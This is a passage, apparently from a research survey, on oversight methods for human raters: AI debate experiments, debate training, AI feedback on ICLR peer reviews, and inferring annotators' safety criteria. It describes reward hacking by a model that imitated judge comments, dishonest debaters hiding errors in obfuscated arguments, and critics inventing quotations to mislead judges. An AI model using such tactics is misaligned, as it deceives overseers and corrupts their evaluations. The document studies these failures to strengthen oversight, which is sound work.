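Xu and colleagues tried a simpler way of offering alternatives. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 points. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points and could be due to chance.

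### From facts to inconsistencies

Neither the DeepMind experiments nor those on confirmation bias and content reporting presented people with contradictions in their own judgments, so applying the results to inconsistencies is an inference. Showing a rater two of her earlier judgments side by side is like showing her quotations, while telling her which one is wrong is like giving her a verdict. If the comparison holds, telling her which one is wrong will improve her judgments when the assistant is right and make them worse when it isn't.

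The comparison is imperfect, because the rater can learn something new about the world from a quotation, whereas she learns only that she has a conflict to resolve when she sees her earlier judgments, and she still has to look at the answers again. The choice of which judgments to show can also steer her, as with the three mortgage answers, so the closest equivalent of evidence would be to show every judgment involved in the conflict.

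In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment closer to this situation. They asked 643 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. Some reviewed them one at a time, with or without a machine's advice about the price, and others reviewed them in pairs. For two of the groups that reviewed pairs, the software picked pairs that the person had ranked differently from most people, but only one of those groups learned why the pairs had been picked.

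Reviewing the selected pairs led people to make more changes and produce more accurate estimates than reviewing estimates one at a time. Telling people about the disagreement made no significant difference. This suggests that people can benefit from a well-chosen comparison without being told which way to change their estimates. Machine advice had larger effects, but it came from a system trained on real prices, and many rating tasks have no equivalent data.

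"Inconsistent" in this experiment meant out of line with the majority, so the software could flag someone whose own estimates were consistent with each other. The selected pairs also made people's estimates more alike, even in the group that didn't know how the software had chosen the pairs. Apartments have real prices, and the majority's ranking was evidently a useful guide to them. If raters were judging which of two condolence messages was kinder, the same procedure could make them agree more without improving anyone's judgment.

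A direct test would use answers whose quality is already known. Raters would compare the answers, and software would find contradictions in each rater's choices. Some raters would see only their conflicting choices, others would also be told which one to change, and a third group would review its choices without help. The researchers would then split the results by whether the advice was right, as Jain and colleagues did with verdicts. Moral questions have no such answer key, so over-reliance is much harder to measure when a chatbot changes someone's moral views.

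## Debates between models before judges with prior beliefs

In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, raters did worst when they read two fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts without responding to each other. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and reply to each other's points, and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, without an opponent. Debate appeals to overseers because one of the models has an incentive to find the weak point in an argument, or in the judge's own beliefs, so the judge does not have to find it alone.

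### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person then picks the model whose statements were the most true and useful. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes each model to raise its own chance of winning at the other's expense.

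The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Alice and Bob may give the same answer, since nobody assigns them sides.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, but she assumes she can get there. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. Alice's argument also has a hidden premise, which Bob exposes by saying that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins. The judge doesn't have to list everything that matters about a holiday, because each debater has a reason to look for the hidden premise that most weakens the other's case.

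A short debate can also settle a question that would take far too long to check in full. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge asks her how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After about 20 splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

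### Errors that nobody can locate

Bob wins that debate only if he can tell which half is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose error neither side could locate, which they call the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

Their simplest illustration uses a 617-digit number that mathematicians knew was not prime but could not factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. It can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

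Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, but they describe a general recipe. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim implies the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains several false claims, and even the debater can't identify them.

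Spot checks do not help much when a single wrong step can make an argument's conclusion false. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If a false conclusion required at least 200 wrong steps, the same 20 checks would catch an error about 99% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough, or robust enough, for random checks to expose its errors.

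They did find a remedy for a related trick, in which a debater makes a vague statement and later claims whichever meaning suits it. The opponent may question a saved copy of the debater that has not seen how the debate continued. The copy must either commit to the details or give answers that conflict with the debater's later ones. The opponent can then show the judge the inconsistency as evidence, much as people in the confirmation-bias experiments caught a chatbot contradicting itself. The remedy doesn't help when the debater is consistent and the error is well hidden.

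*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the main theoretical reply. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob states how probable he thinks each one is, without having to find the false one. Alice must then challenge one of his estimates as too high or too low, which she can't do reliably if she doesn't know where the error is either. The guarantee holds only if tiny changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion. A chain of a thousand steps that fails if any step fails doesn't meet this condition, because it holds 90% of the time if each step is 99.99% likely to be right, but only 37% of the time if each is 99.9% likely.

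In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this version of the game on long texts with checkable answers. They report that the incentives were misaligned in practice, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Even a short argument can fail if the judge has already made up her mind. Irving and colleagues worried that if one debater opens with a falsehood the judge believes, the other's reply may rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus (the "mainstream" group) and 34 sceptics.

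Each person judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. Someone who believes in masks can easily misjudge that claim. After giving a confidence rating, each person questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, then judged the claim again. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

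| Judges and format | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 19.9% |

The percentages are shares of all sessions, and some of the switching figures are calculated from totals that Rahman and colleagues report. In their abstract, they give debate's improvement as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The differences vary between the groups because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy and raised sceptics' somewhat. The 4.7-point difference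 could be due to chance.

Judges who started with the wrong answer ended with the right one about 45% of the time after either debate or consultancy. Those who started with the right answer gave it up less often after debate (15%) than after consultancy (31%). At least here, having an opponent mainly protected judges from bad arguments.

The consultancy sessions also directly measure over-reliance. In 140 of them, the judge had the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge switched in 51% of these sessions (61% for mainstream judges and 39% for sceptics). When the judge had the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched 75% of the time.

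Rahman and colleagues also tracked judges' confidence, counting it as positive when the judge's answer was right and negative when it was wrong. On this scale, debate moved mainstream judges 15.3 points towards the truth, while consultancy moved them 12.6 points away from it. Sceptics moved 14.6 points towards the truth with debate and 6.9 with consultancy, though the change with consultancy could be due to chance.

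Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether she was right, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, barely better than that, and 0.335 after consultancy, clearly worse. They were overconfident in both cases.

The 896 sessions came from 68 people, so they provide less information than sessions with 896 different judges would. The models could also cite reference material on each claim, which probably helped the true side, but many questions that overseers face have no such material.

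### Ten technologies and a coin toss

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers, and analysed judgments from 507 people across five experiments. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

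A participant first chose between two general statements, then between two specific ones. For example, the general statements might be that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The specific statements would then be that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable. The researchers wrote each pair so that a mistaken general belief would make the false specific statement more tempting.

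People's answers matched their general belief in this way only 67% of the time. In the other cases, people often held two views that were hard to reconcile, and nobody pointed this out to them. One such pair was that no supersonic aircraft had ever worked and that the government had restricted an existing market for them.

The participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three statements of up to 100 words. In the supersonic debate, one copy argued that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. The other cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. A judge who had assumed that no such aircraft ever flew could see that the first argument depended on that assumption.

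| | People | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 4 | 19 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 18 | 16 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the group initially scored below chance, and groups that start unusually low tend to rise when tested again. With 92 people, guessing could also produce a final score of 57.6%. Two other groups provide a check because they read debates of the same kind before discussing them with other judges. Their scores rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%.

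Across the three groups, the accuracy of the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight corrected a mistake and 25 abandoned a right answer. The gain is about 10 points instead of 16, but it is based on many more people, and the final score is clearly above chance.

Consultancy changed people's minds more often than debate did, but at similar rates whether they had started out right or wrong. About 44% of those who were right gave up their answer, and 41% of those who were wrong corrected theirs. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after debate. Overseers who judged the two methods by how confident they felt afterwards would therefore prefer consultancy, even though it had not helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

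Debate improved accuracy more among people who began with the mistaken general belief (from 20% to 44%) than among those who began with the correct one (from 62% to 70%), though neither change is significant on its own. Even after reading the debate, the first group was wrong more often than right.

### Whether a correction spreads

If a judge changes her mind about the 1970s ban but still thinks that no supersonic aircraft ever existed, the debate has corrected one judgment and created a new inconsistency. Carro and colleagues tested for this with another 89 people. For example, after the debate about the ban, they asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a failed test flight. Someone who had revised her general belief should find the commercial flight more plausible.

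Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on a different question after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carried over, because people who answered the debated question itself scored almost the same, 57.6%. But the uncertainty on the difference between those two scores runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could have carried over fully or hardly at all. The 58.4% is also not significantly better than guessing.

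The design adds to the doubt, because the second question may have been easier than the first and no group answered it without reading a debate. A stronger test would ask everyone both specific questions and the general one twice, with only some of them reading a debate in between. It would also need more people, since detecting a rise from 50% to 58% takes about 300, even if the test only has to show that their answers beat chance.

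### Votes, panels and mistaken majorities

Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges might overcome the biases of one. Carro and colleagues tested this by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. With either method, 14 more groups were right after the debate than before it, and weighting added only two correct groups to the count after the debate.

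Voting exaggerates whatever tendency the judges already have. If three judges are each right with probability $p$ and make independent mistakes, their majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 0.586$, the accuracy of the 324 people after debate, this gives 62.8%, close to what the groups achieved. For $p = 0.44$, it gives 41%. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% in groups where most members began with the mistaken general belief, so a panel of such people would still usually be wrong. Weighting votes by confidence can help because confident judges were more often right. Of those who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% had the right answer.

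Discussing the debate in small groups helped less than voting. With discussion, people's accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Carro and colleagues also used weaker AI models as judges, with uneven results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. The accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly without debate, so debate could add little. Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges. When they gave models the profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of real people, the models judged 78.5% of claims correctly after debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

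In a further experiment, Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs through their instructions and had them discuss a debate as judges in panels of three or seven. Judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and those who were right switched more often than those who were wrong.

| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
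| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, discussion was more likely to remove a lone correct judgment than a lone mistaken one, even though the correct minorities had been more confident beforehand. The difference between uniform and mixed panels is statistically clear only for panels of seven, and the mixed panels also had varied invented personalities, which may have mattered more than the different models. A judge told to hold a false belief may also have been obeying its instructions instead of weighing the arguments. These panels contained no people, so the results don't show whether human minorities behave this way. A developer who plans to replace a human panel with copies of one model should still expect the copies' agreement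 to be weaker evidence than it seems.

### Training debaters to win

The models in these experiments were only prompted to argue. Irving and colleagues proposed training them to win, which might teach them to expose errors or to exploit the judge. Early results depended heavily on who was debating. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debate between people who could read a text hidden from the judge led to more accurate judgments than consultancy did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win could make a judge more accurate.

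In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied whether debate keeps a judge reliable throughout training. They trained one Gemini model to write solutions to mathematics problems as Alice and criticise them as Bob. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't use them in training.

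They compared this with training Alice alone to score well with the same judge. Her solutions improved at first, but then her accuracy fell while the judge's scores kept rising. She had learned to write comments as if she were the judge, and did this almost every time by 60% of the way through training. With Bob present, the judge stayed about as accurate as before and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her best accuracy with Bob was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% alone and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers.

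This happened only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words worked, though they stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often accepted them. Instructing Bob to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because his reward still depended on getting them rejected.

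Other recent studies also find that results depend on the judge. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that debate training improved answers, but critics also learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections (*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*). In *Debate with self-play best of N optimization* (2026), extra rounds of debate made judges harder to exploit, but optimizing both sides worked about as well as optimizing one side against a fixed critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that debate beats consultancy only if the judge is above a certain level of ability (*When does debate help a weak judge?*).

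All these training experiments used AI judges, and most used problems with checkable answers. They don't show what a debater would learn if its reward came from people with their own opinions.

### What an opponent can cancel

Debate seems to offer protection against steering, since anything one model does to sway the judge, the other can answer. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough way to test that idea. Let $b$ be the judge's initial leaning towards the right answer, $t$ the force of the argument for it and $f$ the force of the argument against it. Then

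$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+t-f)}}$$

| Situation | $b$ | $t$ | $f$ | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant argues for the wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Debate between equally persuasive sides | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Debate in which truth has a small advantage | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 62% |
| The same debate, with a judge who leans the wrong way | −1 | 2.5 | 2 | 38% |

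If two debaters are equally persuasive, the judge ends up where she started. Her judgment improves only if the truth is easier to argue for. Even then, a small advantage may not overcome a mistaken belief. For example, the last judge in the table goes from 27% to 38%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who began with a wrong general belief also improved a good deal but stayed below half.

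The evidence that truth has an advantage is encouraging but limited. People who read those debates gave up wrong answers about twice as often as right ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, in which models won more often when they defended what they already believed. However, a separate model rated the arguments they made against their own beliefs as better written. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier successes with simple methods of oversight and concluded that people had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

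An opponent also can't expose an error that it shares. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. each assigned one debater to the true answer, which guaranteed that someone would argue for it. A developer who doesn't know the answer can't do that. Two copies of a model may both believe the same falsehood, and then neither will challenge it. In the 2025 experiment, models that could choose a side tended to pick the one that would suit the judge's described personality, even when it conflicted with their own beliefs. If both debaters did so, neither would challenge the judge's prejudice.

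Pieces of evidence can also share a flaw. Suppose five studies support a claim but all use the same faulty dataset. A judge who hears about them one at a time may count them as five separate reasons. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate may fail on questions that call for broad judgment, partly because related evidence is hard to combine.

A dishonest debater can exploit the judge's mistakes if it can predict them. Suppose she is wrong about 5% of the simple questions on which a debate might end. If the debate ended on one of these at random, she would be misled 5% of the time. But if a dishonest debater can steer it towards any of 50 such questions, there is a 92% chance that she is wrong about at least one. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written at the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, treats such errors as a weakness of debate and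 outlines rule changes that would only partly reduce the risk.

Developers could measure some of this before relying on debate. They could run test debates in which both debaters defend wrong answers or argue from the same false premise, and let the judge reject both sides. Irving and colleagues already wanted judges to reward a debater who shows that a question can't be settled. If judges almost never reject both sides in these tests, their verdicts in real debates show only which debater argued better.

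## AI feedback to peer reviewers on their own reviews

AI models can debate the question a judge has to decide, but they can also comment on the judge's own written reasoning. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of this, a randomized trial in which an AI system commented on 18,946 reviews at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. ICLR reviewers judge research papers, not AI outputs, but like many raters they give scores and write reasons for them.

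### What the agent commented on

The system, called the Review Feedback Agent, looked for three faults:

- *Vague criticism*, such as a complaint that a paper's novelty is limited, with no earlier work named. The agent asked for specifics.
- *Questions the paper already answers*. The agent quoted the relevant passage and asked whether it settled the matter.
- *Unprofessional remarks*, such as telling the authors they are not fit for research. The agent suggested rewording them.

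This feedback mostly helps with the reviewer's own judgment. In one example from the agent's instructions, a reviewer calls a method "not innovative enough" and then admits to not being an expert. The agent should suggest that she phrase the point as a question, since she claims more than she says she knows.

The researchers limited the agent's influence on verdicts. They did not show it the reviewer's scores, and they told it to improve the points already in a review without adding new ones. Reviewers could ignore its feedback. Zou promised in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* that only the reviewer and the program chairs would see the agent's comments, and that the comments would play no part in acceptance decisions.

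These limits make the feedback less useful. Without access to the scores, an agent can't notice when a score doesn't fit the reasons given for it. If it may not raise new criticisms, it can't help with a flaw the reviewer missed, and reviewers often miss flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw.

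The rule against new points was also hard to keep. One reviewer complained that a paper had not looked at visual tasks beyond classification. To show how the comment could be more useful, the agent wrote two sample questions about object detection and segmentation. The reviewer pasted both into the review word for word, so the authors had to answer questions the agent had written.

The agent was also instructed to skip reviewers' comments about a paper's strengths, so it would ask a reviewer to explain "not novel" but not "very novel". If the feedback changed verdicts at all, this asymmetry would probably make them more favourable to the papers.

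### Five models and four tests

An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the software sent it through five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different instructions:

1. Two copies separately read the paper and the review, and drafted feedback on comments that had one of the faults.
2. A third merged the two lists and removed duplicates.
3. A fourth checked quotations and factual claims against the paper, and deleted feedback that was wrong or nitpicking.
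4. A fifth put the remaining feedback into a standard format.

The feedback then had to pass four automated reliability tests, which rejected any that only praised the reviewer, mistakenly addressed the paper's authors, repeated what the reviewer had already said or had the wrong format. After one failure the software ran the whole process again, and after a second it sent nothing.

None of the four tests checked whether the feedback was true. That check was left to the fourth copy, which might misread a paper in the same way as the first two. The researchers reduced this risk by telling the agent to point out a misunderstanding only when it was certain and could quote the paper. As a result, it rarely pointed one out, and most of its feedback asked reviewers to be more specific.

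### What reviewers changed

The researchers randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. About one in six of the selected reviews received no feedback, usually because the agent found nothing to improve.

Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the feedback because it leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but were already good, while the control group still includes such reviews. Even if reviewers updated none of the selected reviews that received no feedback, the update rate across all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the effect is large either way.

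Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the agent's 69,836 suggestions, or fewer than one in five. The adoption count comes from another model, whose labels matched human labels on 92% of a test sample.

| | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in review length | +7 words | +21 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who changed a score after authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
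| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' responses | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer exchanges as a sign of engagement. That is plausible, but a review with more specific demands also takes longer to answer, whether or not the demands are reasonable.

Average scores did not change significantly more in the feedback group than in the control group, and the difference in acceptance rates could be real or due to chance. With about 3,850 papers in the control group and twice as many in the feedback group, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. A rise of 3.3 points would matter to authors, and a rise is what one would expect from an agent that questions only criticism.

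### Clearer reviews and better verdicts

Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revisions, without being told which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, by Zou and Thakkar, presents this as the share of cases in which the feedback improved a review. But the 100 pairs came only from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The comparison also left out reviewers who had revised without any feedback, and their revisions may have been improvements too.

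Length may account for some of the preference, since reviewers who updated after feedback added 80 words on average. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. In their own trial at another AI conference in 2026, they randomly assigned papers either to a policy that let reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish their writing, or to a ban. Reviews under the first policy were 7% longer, and senior reviewers rated them slightly higher, but adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. Paper scores and acceptance rates were almost identical under the two policies.

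A clearer review can still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper a low score for "limited novelty", and the agent asks which earlier work she has in mind. She might name a paper that does the same thing, in which case her score was right and her review now explains it. She might search, find nothing and raise her score. Or she might cite a loosely related paper to defend a score she had already settled on. A blinded reader might prefer all three revisions to the original because they are more specific, but the feedback corrected her verdict only in the second case. In the third, it led her to give a bad verdict better support.

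In one exchange from the trial, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset. It is hard to tell whether the reviewer had wanted those results all along or had replaced an answered objection with a new one.

Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether verdicts became more accurate, which would have been hard at a real conference. They mention a 2014 experiment in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions. Greater agreement between reviewers would therefore be a useful result, though reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Papers with planted errors would give a better test, particularly if some reviewers had first criticised a sound part of the paper and the agent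 could prompt them to reconsider.

### How reviewers received it

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 people who had received the feedback and interviewed nine of them. Forty said they had intended to revise their reviews, and 29 (57%) said they did. That is about twice the revision rate in the trial, so these volunteers were probably unusually interested in the feedback or unusually diligent.

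Their revisions mostly added explanation or clarified the wording. One reviewer reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions", which fits the trial's results on scores. On average, respondents found the feedback relevant and were willing to use it again, but did not rate it as constructive. Many called it generic. One complained that it told reviewers to be more detailed without telling them how. Another had asked the authors for an extra experiment, and the agent suggested also asking why they hadn't done it.

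Part of the problem was that the feedback arrived after reviewers had submitted their reviews and considered the work finished, and some resented criticism at that stage. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30). They may have written better reviews to begin with or been too sure of themselves, but the survey data aren't enough to tell which. A developer who relies on optional feedback should expect raters who are more confident in their own judgment to use it less.

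### When the reasons do not fit the score

One interviewee wanted a tool that would flag a low score with a very short review. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, tried a more ambitious check on one paper that ICLR had rejected. They gave ChatGPT 5.1 the text of the four original reviews without the ratings. For each review, the model inferred the rating that best fitted the text and listed any faults it found.

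| Original rating | Rating inferred from the text | Faults the model reported |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Superficial, inaccurate, misguided |
| 6 | 8 | Superficial |
| 6 | 6 | Inaccurate, superficial |
| 8 | 8 | Minor inaccuracy |

ICLR's scale has only the values 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it, so the model classified the first review as weak support for a paper the reviewer had wanted to reject.

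The reviewer may have been harsher than her reasons justified, had a serious objection that she never wrote down, or given one weakness more weight than the model did. Or the model's score may have been too high. In both mismatches, the model's score was the higher one. When the model rated its own critique of the paper, it gave an 8 and reported no faults, while four people who read that critique gave the paper a 5 or a 6. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) similarly found that reviews written entirely by language models gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality.

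Another weakness of the comparison is that the original ratings date from after the authors had replied, but the model did not see the replies. A reviewer who changed her rating during the discussion without rewriting her review would appear inconsistent, even if the review and the new rating were each reasonable when she wrote them.

Asking several people to infer ratings from the same reviews would help show whether the mismatch comes from the review or the model. If they also read the first review as a 6, the 
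problem is in the review. Even then, only the reviewer can say whether to raise the score or add the missing reason. Wang and colleagues could not ask her, because the original reviewers were anonymous and took no part in the study. A tool for reviewers could put this question to her by showing her text beside the scale's definition of a 3, "reject, not good enough", without the model's number. This would be more like the quotations that helped people check facts than the verdicts that caused over-reliance.

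### Four ratings from one critique

The four people who read the model's critique were researchers in AI security and machine learning who were part of the same study. Each rated the paper after reading the critique, which contained no rating. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the range shrank from five points to one, and the majority moved from just above the threshold or higher to just below it.

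This could be because the new raters all read the same detailed list of strengths and weaknesses, while the original reviewers each noticed different things about the paper. People who know the same facts should agree more, and their agreement may then be a sign of better judgment.

The raters may instead have lost their independence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the long list anchored everyone near the borderline. If so, the four ratings contain little more information than one. Suppose each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two raters have correlation $\rho$. The error in the average of four ratings then has variance

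$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+3\rho)}{4}$$

If the four reviewers' errors are independent, $\rho = 0$ and averaging their ratings cuts the variance to a quarter of a single rater's. If the critique pushes them all in the same direction and $\rho = 0.8$, the variance is still 85% of a single rater's. An editor would see four people agreeing but have only about as much evidence as from 1.2 independent opinions.

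The four new ratings fit both explanations, but they could also be due to chance. Two of the four original reviewers gave a 5 or a 6. If half of all reviewers would do so for this paper, four new raters would all do so one time in 16, even without a critique. The researchers had also picked the paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, and a new group would probably have disagreed less whatever it read. Two of the new raters consulted the paper itself and two did not, but all four ratings were so close that comparing the two pairs doesn't show how much the critique influenced them.

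All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their work. The fourth, who had consulted the paper and worried that the critique might be biased, thought it made the work worse. Developers will be tempted by the savings, so the effect on raters' independence deserves a proper experiment. Researchers could take many papers with planted flaws and have some raters work alone, some share one critique, and some each read a different critique of the same paper. Some of the critiques would omit the planted flaw. If raters who shared such a critique missed the flaw more often than those who worked alone, and agreed with one another when they missed it, the critique would have reduced that independence.

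## Recovering unwritten labelling criteria and testing written rules for conflict

Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT infer a reviewer's rating from her written reasons. Many raters leave no reasons, so other researchers infer the criteria from the ratings. A rater could then compare the inferred criteria with those she thinks she uses. Written rules need a different check, because two of them may require opposite labels for the same answer.

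### Fitting a rule to one rater's labels

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, build a small model of each rater, which they call an *annotator policy model*. It predicts from the content of a text whether that rater will label it unsafe. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads texts from a safety dataset and lists the words and phrases that bear on safety. Software removes near-duplicates and groups the rest, and GPT-4o names each group. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, become "ammunition". This produced 483 concepts.
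2. Software marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. The marks record only what is in the text, not whether it is harmful.
3. The researchers fit a simple model that predicts one rater's labels from these marks.
4. They compare two raters' models to find concepts or rules that appear in only one of them.

The model in step 3 can be a list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions ammunition and gives instructions, or names a drug and a price". It can also be a weighted sum:

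$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j c_j)}}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the text contains concept $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_j$ is the weight the rater seems to give that concept, and $b$ sets the chance of an "unsafe" label when the text contains none of the concepts. Suppose $b=-3$, weapons have a weight of 2 and instructions have a weight of 2.5. A text with neither has a 5% chance of being labelled "unsafe", a text with only weapons has a 27% chance, and a text with both has an 82% chance.

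The weights can't be negative and the rules can't contain "not", because the researchers assume that a text is unsafe for what it contains. These restrictions prevent absurd rules such as "unsafe if it does not mention food", but they also make exceptions hard to express. If a rater objects to weapons except in history lessons, the model can't directly represent her rule.

### Checking the fitted models

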